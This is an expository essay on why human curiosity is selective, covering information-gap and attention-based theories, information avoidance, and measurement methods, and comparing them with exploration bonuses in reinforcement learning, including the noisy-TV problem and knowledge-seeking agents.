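# What makes human curiosity selective, and lessons for intrinsic motivation in agents

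## What curiosity means in people and in learning agents

Curiosity is the desire to know or explore something for its own sake. Psychologists have studied it since the late nineteenth century, and since the early 1990s computer scientists have built a rough counterpart of it into programs that learn by trial and error. Human curiosity is selective. The same person may pay to learn the answer to a trivia question, ignore chemistry, and decline to see the result of a free medical test.

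These cases differ in more than the amount of curiosity involved, so an explanation of one may not explain the other two. The trivia player is choosing among things to learn, and weighs each answer against other answers and whatever else the money would buy. The patient may care far more about the test result than about any trivia answer, but does not want to know it because of what it might be. The person who ignores chemistry has usually not weighed any particular answer, because they see chemistry as something for other people and its questions never come up.

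The patient's case is an example of information avoidance, which Sweeny and colleagues (2010) define as preventing or delaying the acquisition of available information that the person may not want. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) calls avoidance active only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if getting it took no money or effort. The second condition matters because someone who skips an expensive test may only be saving money. It also distinguishes the patient from the person who never opens a chemistry book, who may only be avoiding months of effort and would probably listen if a friend explained over dinner why bread browns.

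He lacks interest, which is a lasting inclination to return to a subject or activity rather than a momentary wish to know one answer. Curiosity about the capital of Mongolia ends when somebody names it, but an interest in geography continues, and the answer may strengthen it.

Noninstrumental information is information that cannot change what a person does or the material reward that follows. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) gives celebrity gossip and the answers to obscure trivia questions as examples. The notion matters because it is hard to observe whether someone seeks information for its own sake. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, use this point against the common view that only internally motivated search counts as curiosity. A child who picks a risky door over a safe one may be curious or may just like risk,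 and a monkey that works for a look at its surroundings may expect the view to be useful. Kidd and Hayden therefore define curiosity more loosely, as a drive for information, whatever the source of that drive. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, also find no agreed definition, though they see growing agreement that curious behaviour involves seeking or reacting to information and does not aim at completing a task.

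The objection is a reason not to infer curiosity from a single act. It is weaker against experiments, where the researcher can make the information useless by design. In one task that Kidd and Hayden describe, a monkey chooses between two gambles with the same odds, the same two possible squirts of juice and the same delay of 2.25 seconds. The only difference is that one gamble immediately signals which squirt is coming. A monkey that prefers this gamble cannot be choosing it to get more juice or to get juice sooner. The preference could still come from a habit of gathering information, which is useful outside the laboratory, and it is not clear that any design could rule this out.

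### Measuring a wish to know

Researchers measure curiosity by asking people to rate it, letting them choose freely, recording how long they look or wait, or putting a price on the answer, but each method is incomplete.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2009), in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, used three of these methods with the same kind of trivia question. People first rated their curiosity about each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers then subtracted each person's average rating and divided by that person's standard deviation. This corrects for people using the scale differently, but it also removes any difference in how curious they are overall, so the adjusted ratings can show which questions a person prefers but not who is more curious. The ratings are also a poor guide to interest, since the researcher picks the questions. Someone who would never open a chemistry book may give a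 well-made chemistry question a 6.

In free-choice studies, researchers offer options that differ in what they reveal and count which ones the subject chooses. The method doesn't depend on language, so it also works with animals and infants. One limitation is that choices show only relative preference, so a person who picks the less dull of two dull topics is recorded the same way as someone who is very interested in the topic.

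Kang and colleagues measured curiosity by people's willingness to wait for an answer. The delay was between 5 and 25 seconds, with every length in that range equally likely. People could give up and move to the next question, but then they would never see the answer. Willingness to wait depends on patience as well as curiosity. With infants, researchers measure looking time instead. In Kidd's experiments, a display ran until the baby looked away for a full second. A long look may mean that the baby wants more or that it is still working out what it has seen.

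Price seems to be the most exact of the measures, but it needs the most care. Another group in the trivia study received 25 tokens for 50 questions and could spend one token per answer. The tokens had no cash value, so people's choices showed which answers they wanted more, but not whether they would pay money for any of them. Other experiments use real money. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe card games in which players can pay a small sum to see their cards early, although seeing them cannot change the winnings. A price of zero is also ambiguous, because a person who offers nothing for a medical result may not care about it or may dread it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to test whether people will pay to avoid the result, as in a herpes-test experiment that Golman and colleagues review.

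None of these methods measures interest very well, because interest shows in whether people come back, and nearly all of the methods fit into a single session.

Different measures of curiosity seem to agree only weakly with one another. *Exploring the Convergence of Curiosity Across Behavioural Tasks and Personality Trait Questionnaires* (2026), a review, finds only mild overlap between what people do in curiosity tasks and how they describe themselves, and the overlap depends on which task and which facet of curiosity are used. In *Individual differences in information demand have a low dimensional structure*, Jach and colleagues (2024) gave 820 people nine tasks and fifteen personality measures. The tasks shared a dimension running from exploration directed at what is uncertain to random exploration. The traits that best predicted a person's place on it included thrill seeking, stress tolerance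 and extraversion, but not central curiosity traits such as openness to experience.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz studied how people explore in bandit tasks, where they choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Estimates of a person's exploration strategy had poor to moderate reliability from one session to the next, and estimates of the same strategy barely correlated across three standard tasks. Some of this is due to the analysis, since Witte and colleagues recommend simpler computational models to improve both reliability and the correlation across tasks. Even so, findings about waiting for trivia answers can't yet be generalized to all curiosity, and *Dimensions, Measures, and Contexts in Psychological Investigations of Curiosity* (2022) found that 34 of the articles it covered (14 percent)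 treated curiosity as a single thing.

### From animal drives to exploration bonuses

Strict behaviourists explained animal behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it, so they had trouble explaining curiosity. Rats left food to explore a new place, and the psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for no tangible reward. Some researchers added curiosity to the list of basic drives, which, as Kidd and Hayden remark, amounts to giving up on finding a direct cause.

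In 1954, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, the attraction to new sights and sounds that fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, a drive to acquire knowledge, which he thought was mainly human. He also distinguished specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, the wish for almost any kind of stimulation, as in boredom. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that the border between perceptual and epistemic curiosity is blurry, because a lasting memory of a new sight is arguably knowledge, and other animals also acquire knowledge.

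Computer scientists became interested in curiosity because their learning programs made no progress without reward. Psychologists had started from the opposite observation, that animals explore even when they get no reward.

The programs in question use reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards instead of worked examples. At each step the agent is in some state, say a particular square of a maze. It takes an action, such as a move to the left. The environment then puts it in a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for acting: for each state, the probability of each action. (Often the agent receives only a partial view of the state, such as a camera image, and the policy has to work from that.) In the standard formulation, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, set out, the aim is a policy that makes the expected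 value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The agent learns by trying actions and shifting its policy towards those that led to larger sums.

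An agent can learn without curiosity as long as rewards come often. An untrained policy is close to random, and random moves will soon reach a reward two steps away. Learning is harder when rewards are sparse and the agent must do many things right before it receives one. If a robot arm needs twenty correct moves in a row, each from four options, random choice succeeds about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or once in 1.1 trillion. Until then every attempt returns zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from because all failures look equally bad. Random moves work better in a corridor where a wrong step only wastes time. They reach an exit a hundred squares away after about 10,000 moves on average, compared with a hundred for a straight walk.

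The remedy is a second reward that the agent computes for itself from its own experience. Hou and colleagues trace the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991 and Sebastian Thrun in 1992. Reward from the task or environment, such as game points, is extrinsic reward. The agent's own addition is intrinsic reward, or an exploration bonus, and the agent learns from the two together:

r = r_extrinsic + β·r_intrinsic

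The weight β sets how much exploration counts. If β = 0.1 and entering a square for the first time earns a bonus of 1, the agent receives 0.1 there even though the game still gives no reward. That is enough to make exploring new squares better than walking in circles. As squares become familiar, their bonus shrinks and the agent moves on to squares farther out. If β is too small, a minor reward near the start can keep the agent there permanently, and if β is too large, the agent may keep exploring the maze long after it has found the exit.

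Designers differ over what the bonus should reward. Novelty is how rarely the agent has encountered a state. Surprise, or prediction error, is how far an observation departs from what the agent predicted. The two often go together, but Modirshanechi and colleagues give an example where they differ. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB, B is rarer than A and so more novel, but neither letter surprises anyone who has learned the pattern. In a random sequence with three As to every B, B is both rarer and more surprising. Other bonuses reward information gain, which is how much an observation changes the learner's beliefs about how the world works, or learning progress, which is how quickly predictions or performance improve with practice. Another option is empowerment, which is how much the agent's actions can influence what it will later observe.

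All of these concern the trivia player's problem of what to learn next. The patient's problem of whether to open the envelope has no obvious place in the formula. A bonus for novelty or information gain is the same size whether the news is good or bad, so an agent with this bonus has no reason to leave the envelope sealed. The formula also has nothing that corresponds to a person's sense that a subject is not for them.

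A weighted sum, which combines points and novelty into a single value before the agent chooses an action, may not describe brains either. Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that it accounts well for how dopamine neurons respond to both reward and novelty. But they cite evidence that partly separate pathways handle reward and information, and that people switch between pursuing one and pursuing the other faster than a fixed sum allows. They favour models with two policies, each learned from its own reward, which compete when the agent chooses an action.

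### Ignorance, chance and the noisy TV

Someone who has just moved to a new town does not know when the morning bus comes. After a week or two at the stop, she knows it comes at about ten past eight. Her early uncertainty was epistemic, meaning that it came from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. But traffic still makes the bus a few minutes early or late, and another year at the stop will not tell her which it will be tomorrow. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the world that more data cannot reduce. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends partly on what the learner can observe. With a live traffic map, she could learn to predict some of the variation in when the bus arrives.

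An agent whose bonus is prediction error can get stuck when it cannot tell what is learnable from what is random. If a maze contains a television showing static, the agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so the bonus for watching stays high while the bonus for every learnable corridor shrinks. A novelty bonus can fail in the same way, because each frame of static is new to the agent. This attraction of a curious agent to endless, unlearnable randomness is called the noisy-TV problem. The television may already be on when the agent arrives, or the agent may hold the remote control and produce new noise by pressing a button. Hou and colleagues trace awareness of the problem to Schmidhuber's work of 1991 and still call it an open problem. It is hard partly because an unexplored corridor and a screen of static both produce large errors at the start of training. The agent can tell them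 apart only with more experience, and it may spend much of that experience in front of the screen.

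## Theories of why people want to know some things and not others

The next frame of television static is as uncertain as anything can be, yet most people would probably soon stop watching. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot explain what people are curious about. The best-known theory that adds another factor is the economist George Loewenstein's information-gap theory. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) define the gap as the distance between what someone knows and what they want to know. They identify earlier versions of the idea in William James, who wrote about gaps in knowledge in 1890, and in Berlyne's work on the discomfort of uncertainty.

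A gap in knowledge makes people curious only if they notice it. Everyone is ignorant of almost everything, and this rarely bothers them because their attention is elsewhere. Hearing half a story or guessing wrong draws their attention to a particular thing they don't know. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, by Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, describes a demonstration in which people tried to name the easternmost state of the United States (Alaska). People were more curious about the answer if they were told after each of three guesses that it was wrong than if they were told about all three errors at the end, although they had ruled out the same number of states either way.

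Loewenstein also wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, why it goes with impulsive behaviour, and why getting the answer so often disappoints. Deprivation explains the intensity well enough, but explaining the disappointment requires another assumption about attention, which he and the economist Russell Golman made later.

Psychologists usually read the theory as implying that curiosity peaks at intermediate knowledge, so that a graph of curiosity against knowledge looks like an upside-down U. It is easy to see why curiosity falls as knowledge becomes complete, because the gap closes. The other side of the U is harder to explain, since a person who knows nothing has the largest gap of all. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, write the theory as a product:

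curiosity = attention to the question × uncertainty about the answer

Entropy measures uncertainty and is 0 bits when one answer is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely and 3 bits when eight are. Curiosity is this uncertainty multiplied by attention. Suppose somebody asks which planet is the hottest. A person who knows only that there are eight planets has 3 bits of uncertainty but may give the question an attention weight of only 0.1, for a curiosity score of 0.3. Someone torn between Venus and Mercury has only 1 bit but may give it a weight of 0.8, for a score of 0.8. Someone who knows it is Venus scores 0. The second person is the most curious only because of the attention weights, which are invented for this example. If the first person's weight were 0.3, that person would score 0.9, and curiosity would fall steadily with knowledge instead of peaking in the middle.

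So the information-gap theory requires attention to increase with knowledge, which does not always happen. Young children play longer with new toys than with familiar ones. In *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, Dubey and Griffiths treat this attraction to novelty as evidence against the theory. They add that it is unclear how the theory applies to someone in a completely unfamiliar environment.

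### What curiosity is for and how it arises

Ten and colleagues compare seven accounts of the inverted U and sort them into two kinds. Normative theories describe what an ideal learner with limited time would study to reach a goal, such as knowing as much as possible. Process theories describe a mental mechanism that makes people curious. Theories of both kinds can be correct, just as people eat both because the body needs energy and because an empty stomach makes them hungry.

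In all three normative theories, the learner should work on whatever adds most to its total competence across many tasks. The theories differ in how much each task counts. Dubey and Griffiths weight a task by the chance of meeting it again. Lisa Son and Rajiv Sethi, who had in mind a student preparing for a test, weight it by its importance to the student. The version of the learning-progress theory that Ten and colleagues use counts all tasks equally.

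None of the three implies that half-known things are always the best to study, because the answer depends on the learning curve. Son and Sethi showed that half-mastered tasks are the best to study when the curve is S-shaped, meaning that progress is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. On such a curve, the gain from a little more study is proportional to b(1 − b), where b is competence on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 0.25 for a half-mastered task and 0.09 for one at either 0.1 or 0.9. But many things are easiest to improve at the start. If every task has diminishing returns from the first minute and all tasks matter equally, the ideal learner picks the one they know least about. Ten and colleagues conclude that the U is a by-product of trying to learn as much as possible, and that we shouldn't expect to find it everywhere.

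Among the process theories, Berlyne's is close to Loewenstein's. Berlyne thought that curiosity comes from conflict between responses, and modeled it as the product of how strongly a stimulus activates the responses and how evenly they compete. John Atkinson's 1957 theory of achievement motivation is about how people choose goals. In his theory, motivation is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is a person's estimate of their chance of success. Son and Sethi derived the same formula for an ideal student, but Atkinson proposed it to describe ambitious people.

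The psychologist Janet Metcalfe and colleagues propose that curiosity grows with the feeling that the answer is close, peaks in the tip-of-the-tongue state, and drops to zero once the answer comes to mind. Metcalfe's process theory and Berlyne's make different testable predictions about a person who almost has a name and has no rival name in mind. That person feels no conflict, so Berlyne's mechanism predicts little curiosity, while Metcalfe's predicts the most.

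Ten and colleagues suggest that all these mechanisms help people learn as much as they can, because each one steers them towards things they partly know and can still learn. They offer this as speculation, supported by studies in which people remembered answers better when they had been curious about them. Those studies don't show whether people divide their time in anything like the best way.

Some of the mechanisms are also vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem. Someone guessing whether a random screen will turn black or white will always be right about half the time, which is the success rate that makes a task most attractive under Atkinson's formula. A learner who chooses tasks by improvement rather than current competence avoids this problem, but performance varies between attempts, so it may take many attempts to tell whether they are improving. Ten and colleagues think frustration may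 eventually drive people away from such tasks.

The normative theories also take the list of tasks as given, a limitation that Ten and colleagues acknowledge. They do not explain how someone who has never thought of chemistry as something to learn comes to add it to the list.

### Dubey and Griffiths' rational analysis

Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths set out to explain why people are sometimes drawn to what is new and sometimes to what they half know. They imagine a learner who will meet some items again later and will get a reward for each correct response. The value of the learner's knowledge is

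V = Σ pᵢ·cᵢ

where pᵢ is the chance of meeting item i again and cᵢ is the learner's confidence of responding to it correctly. A learner who will meet item A with probability 0.5 and is 80 percent confident about it gets 0.4 from that item, however hard it was to learn.

The next step is to ask how V changes with study. Suppose that confidence follows the curve c = 1 − e^(−t), where t is the amount of study so far. Confidence then rises quickly at first and more slowly later. The slope of this curve is e^(−t), so further study of an item adds to V at the rate p·e^(−t). For three items that the learner has studied for 0, 1 and 3 units, the rates are:

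| Study so far (t) | Confidence (c) | Gain if p = 1 for every item | Gain if p grows in proportion to t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The least known item is most worth learning about when every item is equally likely to return, but the middle item is when p grows with past exposure. In that case, the unfamiliar item is unlikely to come up again, so the learner can ignore it, and there is almost nothing left to learn about the familiar one. The last column uses p = t to show the ranking, so its values of p are relative weights, not probabilities.

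Dubey and Griffiths illustrate this with a person living in San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If she is about to move to Kakamega for a job, her past experience no longer predicts well what she will need to know, and she becomes more curious about the weather in the unfamiliar town.

In the model, some items can also be easier to learn than others. If an item has learning rate g, its gain becomes p·g·e^(−g·t). At the start, the gain is 2 for an easy item with g = 2 and 0.5 for a hard item with g = 0.5. After one unit of study on each, the gain is 0.27 for the easy item and 0.30 for the hard one. A learner who always studies the item with the highest gain therefore moves from easy items to harder ones.

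Ten and colleagues point out that Dubey and Griffiths are not quite right to say their main predictions hold for any curve on which confidence rises with exposure. Son and Sethi's S-shaped curve is one exception. Also, if confidence rose in a straight line until mastery and p grew with it, the best choice would be the item closest to completion.

To test the model, Dubey and Griffiths gave about 250 people forty trivia questions and let them reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Everyone knew that a quiz on ten of the questions would follow, paying eight cents per correct answer. One group heard that the quiz would favour questions they already felt confident about, and they mostly revealed answers they were moderately sure of. The other group heard that the quiz questions would be chosen at random, and they revealed more answers the less confident they were. The model predicts this switch,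 but a theory based only on novelty or only on intermediate knowledge would not. The first group's fitted curve peaks at about 48 percent confidence, somewhat below the 63 percent implied by the exponential curve, but Dubey and Griffiths chose the exponential form for convenience.

The quiz makes the result hard to interpret because the answers were worth money. Someone with no curiosity, who only wanted the eight cents, would have shown the same switch. Dubey and Griffiths define curiosity as information-seeking whatever its motive, so their definition covers this case, but the experiment reveals little about wanting to know something for its own sake. Before anyone mentioned a quiz, both groups had rated themselves most curious about questions whose answers they were moderately sure of. That fits the model if people ordinarily assume that familiar things will come up again, but it fits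 the information-gap theory equally well.

Outside the laboratory, p is the learner's own estimate, and it can be wrong. Dubey and Griffiths use this to explain why people watch British detective shows. Knowing who the murderer was would be very useful if the victim were a friend, and good acting makes the case feel that close. They compare the shows to doughnuts, which appeal to a taste for sugar and fat that was once useful. The explanation is plausible, but a similar one could be given for almost any useless thing people want to know. The model is easiest to test when an experimenter fixes p, but in this experiment fixing p also made the information materially useful.

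### When knowing can be worse than not knowing

In Dubey and Griffiths' model, neither p nor e^(−t) can be negative, so information never has negative value. The model therefore cannot explain why a patient would refuse a free test result, and Dubey and Griffiths leave such cases to future work.

In *Would You Want to Know?*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that people consider the instrumental, hedonic and cognitive value of information, meaning its effects on action, feeling and understanding. An exam mark may help a student decide whether to resit, please or upset her, and sharpen her picture of her own ability. Each effect can be positive, negative or zero, and the student looks at the mark if the sum is positive. She is more likely to look if she thinks she did well. The theory also separates being curious from seeking information, since a person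 may badly want to know whether they carry a gene for cancer and still choose not to find out because the answer would be too upsetting.

It is not obvious why a patient should expect a test result to make her feel worse. If she thinks she has a 50 percent chance of a disease, her feelings already reflect that risk. The result will make her either more worried or relieved, and if her beliefs are reasonable, these changes cancel out on average. Some economists answer that bad surprises hurt more than good ones please. Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler objected that many models of this kind unrealistically imply that a person who avoids news when expecting the worst must also avoid it when expecting the best.

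Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, solve the puzzle with attention. In their theory a belief affects how a person feels only as far as the person attends to it, and news attracts attention because it is surprising. For a single question, and leaving aside money and other material outcomes, they write utility (how good a state of mind is for the person) as

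u = w·(v − H)

where w is attention to the question, v is how pleasant the possible answers are on average, weighted by their probabilities, and H is the entropy. Uncertainty is unpleasant in itself, which is why H has a minus sign.

Suppose having the disease scores −10, being healthy scores 0, and the patient thinks each is equally likely. Her expected score v is then −5, and her uncertainty H is 1 bit. If her attention is 1, her utility before opening the envelope is 1 × (−5 − 1) = −6. Opening it removes the uncertainty but raises her attention to 1.5. Her utility will then be either 1.5 × (−10) = −15 or 0, which averages −7.5. She expects opening the envelope to leave her 1.5 worse off, so she keeps it sealed.

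That loss combines a gain of 1 and a loss of 2.5. Ending the uncertainty would have gained her 1 if her attention had stayed at 1, and Golman and Loewenstein call this gain curiosity. She loses 2.5 because her attention to an unpleasant belief increases. In Sharot and Sunstein's terms, the effect on understanding is +1, the effect on feeling is −2.5, and the effect on action is zero because nothing can be done about the disease. If there were a treatment worth 2 on average, the sum would be +0.5 and she would open the envelope.

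In Golman and Loewenstein's account, the extra attention does not last, because surprise fades and a settled question stops mattering. Attention eventually falls below its original level. They use this to explain why satisfied curiosity disappoints, as when people listen eagerly to gossip and soon forget it. It also means that avoiding bad news may be a mistake in the long run. They cite a study of people who had undergone a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into a bag. Patients whose colostomy might be reversed were happier at first than those whose colostomy was permanent, but before long the permanent group was happier.

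The same theory can account for the person who ignores chemistry. A question that never comes to mind gets no attention, so its answer is worth nothing to that person, however uncertain the answer is. In Golman and Loewenstein's account, circumstances mostly determine which questions come to mind.

### Whether any result could count against these theories

Sharot and Sunstein's theory can explain any single choice. If one patient opens the envelope and another does not, usefulness may have outweighed dread for the first but not the second. Sharot and Sunstein present the theory as a framework to guide research, and it can be tested only if the same weights must explain many choices by the same person. Later work by Sharot's group is a step toward such a test. According to Neuroscience News' *Whether People Inform Themselves or Remain Ignorant Is Due to Three Factors*, the group found that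 most people mainly consider either how the information will make them feel, how useful it is, or how often they think about the subject. Researchers could use a person's main consideration to predict their next choice, then check whether the prediction was right.

Kobayashi and Ravaioli (2019) give an example of such a constraint from a related theory, which holds that people seek information partly to savour the separate components of a coming reward. The parameters fitted to each person's choices were consistent whether the information was about gains or losses. If the model had needed new parameters for losses, its flexibility would have looked more like a defect.

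Golman and Loewenstein defend their theory by arguing that it fits within Sharot and Sunstein's but assumes more, and so makes more specific predictions. For example, it predicts that if every possible answer to a question is neutral or pleasant, and nothing else depends on it, a person who is aware of the question will want the answer. Nobody should refuse to be told whether a tree is an oak or an elm if finding out takes no effort. In practice, getting an answer always takes some effort. When Golman and colleagues offered the solution of a picture puzzle to 475 people who had failed to solve it, 32 would not click a button even once to see it. These refusals don't refute the theory, because even one click takes some effort.

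Golman and Loewenstein's theory predicts that people want information more when they expect it to be good. This prediction is a better test of the theory because two rival theories predict the opposite. In those theories, people who think well of themselves avoid feedback to protect that opinion, while people who think badly of themselves have reason to seek it. Golman and colleagues gave 498 people an easy or a hard test of recognising emotions in faces, then offered to show them their score if they did three minutes of dull, unpaid work. In the easy group, 58.5 percent finished the work, compared with 43.7 percent in the hard group. This favours Golman and Loewenstein's theory, although a hard test may also leave people less willing to do more work.

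One remaining objection is that theorists can adjust attention after the fact to fit the results. Golman and colleagues partly answer this by defining the importance of a question, one of the things that attract attention to it, as how much a person's happiness depends on the answer, which can be measured separately. In another experiment with the faces test, they promised people a bonus of either $1 or 5 cents for a good score and asked how happy they would be with and without it. Winning made about twice as much difference to expected happiness when the bonus was $1. As predicted, more people in the $1 group did the unpaid work to learn their exact score (42.3 percent against 30.9 percent), although everyone would find out anyway whether they had won.

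The theory's predictions are least definite for the patient. If a phone call from her doctor triples her attention to the disease, from 1 to 3, before she decides, her choice depends on how much attention the news adds. If it still adds 0.5, ending the uncertainty is now worth 3 to her and the extra attention still makes her worse off by 2.5, so she opens the envelope. But if the news raises her attention by half, from 3 to 4.5, the extra attention makes her worse off by 7.5, and she is more determined than before to keep the envelope sealed. Golman and Loewenstein find it more intuitive that news has a larger effect on someone who is already paying attention, but admit that under this assumption they cannot predict when people will start to avoid bad news. Their predictions about neutral and pleasant answers hold under both assumptions.

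The normative theories face a similar complaint. Ten and colleagues observe that their proponents assume particular weights and learning curves without committing to tests of whether people's real ones match. If an experiment finds no inverted U, a defender can say the learning curves had the wrong shape. The reply is that an experimenter can measure the curves first and then predict where the U should appear and where it should vanish. Ten and colleagues consider this an advantage over theories built by starting with the U and looking for a mechanism to produce it.

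Golman and Loewenstein also propose a way to test their theory on a real case of avoidance. Few people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, take the genetic test, but more do so once they notice symptoms. One explanation is that symptoms make the disease more probable. Golman and Loewenstein think symptoms matter because they draw attention to the disease, so the person can no longer avoid thinking about it. If so, people who had to wait for the test after noticing a symptom should become less inclined to take it as the surprise wore off, even though their risk had not changed.

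## How exploration bonuses are defined and what can be proved about them

A programmer who gives an agent an exploration bonus has to write a formula that a computer can evaluate at every step, whereas a theory of human curiosity can leave an attention weight or a learning curve unspecified until data have been collected. The formulas are cruder than the theories, but they are exact enough for mathematicians to prove what an agent would do if it maximized one of them perfectly.

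### What each bonus pays for

The simplest novelty bonus is

r = 1/√N

where N is the number of times the agent has met a state, including the present visit. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. It needs only a tally, but a tally is useless if no state ever recurs exactly, as with camera images in which the shadows keep moving. Marc Bellemare and colleagues got around this in 2016 with the pseudo-count. Their agent has a model that gives every possible observation a probability. If ρ is the probability of an observation just before the agent sees it, and ρ′ is the probability that the updated model gives to seeing it again, the pseudo-count is

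N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one sighting of an image raises the probability the model assigns to it from 3/10 to 4/11, the pseudo-count is 3. If the sighting had barely changed the probability, the pseudo-count would have been much larger, because the model must already have been trained on many similar images. Seeing one image can therefore raise the pseudo-count of another that differs only in a shadow.

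The formula for surprise is

r = −log₂ p

where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. An event with probability 1/8, for instance, carries 3 bits of surprise. The agent needs a model that predicts its next observation. The surprise it should expect on average is the entropy of its forecast, which is also how the information-gap theory measures uncertainty. An agent with this bonus is therefore a little like a person in that theory who pays equal attention to every question.

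Information gain requires the agent to have beliefs about how the world works, in the form of a probability for each hypothesis w:

r = Σ new(w)·log₂[new(w)/old(w)]

Here old(w) and new(w) are the probabilities of w before and after the observation. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and the old beliefs. If an agent thinks a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives a bonus of 1 bit, and trying again gives none. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) defines the gain slightly differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions agree on average but can differ for a single observation. If an observation reduces an agent's confidence in one of two hypotheses from 90 to 50 percent, the entropy of its beliefs rises by 0.53 bits, so the bonus is −0.53 bits under the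 entropy definition and 0.74 bits under the divergence definition.

In either version, the agent has to revise the probability of every hypothesis after every observation. This is easy when the agent only has to learn whether a door is locked, but infeasible when it learns from camera images. Practical methods such as VIME, by Rein Houthooft and colleagues, therefore approximate the agent's beliefs with a neural network that has a probability distribution over its weights.

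The formula for learning progress is

r = error of the old predictor − error of the new predictor

The agent has to store an earlier copy of its predictor and test it and the current predictor on the same data. If the two errors came from different data, the agent could earn a bonus without learning anything, by walking from a cluttered room into an empty one. Schmidhuber's version, compression progress, measures how much more the updated program can compress the agent's whole stored history than the old program could.

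The formula for empowerment is

r = max I(A; Y), where I(A; Y) = H(A) − H(A | Y)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; Y) over all ways of choosing the actions, where A is a sequence of n actions and Y is what the agent observes at the end of it. I(A; Y) measures how much an onlooker who saw only Y would learn about which actions the agent had taken. One-step empowerment is 2 bits in the middle of an empty room, where four moves lead to four different squares, and zero in a locked cupboard. Computing it requires a model of what the agent's actions do, and with four actions and ten steps there are about a million possible sequences. Familiarity does not reduce this bonus, since an agent has as much influence in a room it knows perfectly as in a new one.

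### Two coins and fifty pictures

Suppose one television channel shows a coin toss every minute, and the agent knows the coin is fair. Every toss carries 1 bit of surprise, however long the agent watches. Information gain is zero because the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin, and learning progress is zero because no forecast can beat fifty-fifty.

On another channel the coin may be biased, and the agent starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2), so a head on the first toss raises its forecast from 1/2 to 2/3. The agent can expect the following number of bits from each toss, averaged over all possible biases. Learning progress is how much the toss reduces expected surprise.

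| Toss | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

Surprise exceeds information gain by 0.72 bits in every row. This difference is the average entropy of a toss for somebody who already knows the coin's bias, so it is the aleatoric part of the agent's uncertainty. Expected surprise is the sum of this noise and the expected information gain, so an agent that maximizes surprise is rewarded for both.

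Information gain and learning progress can also differ. If the second coin happens to be exactly fair, the agent's first forecast was already the best possible. After one toss, its forecast leans towards one side, and its average surprise rises from 1 to about 1.08 bits. The agent has gained information about the coin, but its learning progress is negative. As it finds out over many tosses that the coin is fair, its total learning progress approaches zero, compared with 0.53 bits for a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time.

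A count bonus handles both coins fairly well, because there are only two faces and each soon becomes familiar. It does worse on a channel that shows one of fifty pictures at random each time. After 200 viewings the agent has seen each picture about four times, so the bonus is still about 1/√4 = 0.5. After 200 viewings of one fixed picture, the bonus would be 1/√200, or about 0.07. Over all 200 viewings, the bonuses total about 139 for the random pictures and 27 for the fixed one, although an agent that knows how the channel works learns nothing from either.

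The count bonus does eventually fade, falling to 0.05 per picture after 20,000 viewings, while the surprise is still log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. With static, the count bonus hardly fades, because even a ten-by-ten screen of black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible frames.

### Agents with no goal except knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent with no task or external reward, whose only goal is to explore its world as well as possible. The agent maximizes surprise by seeking observations it considers improbable. This works in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result. The noise term is zero there, so surprise equals information gain, and Orseau proved that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the long run. In a random world, surprise also includes noise, so it no longer equals information gain. Orseau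 acknowledged in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

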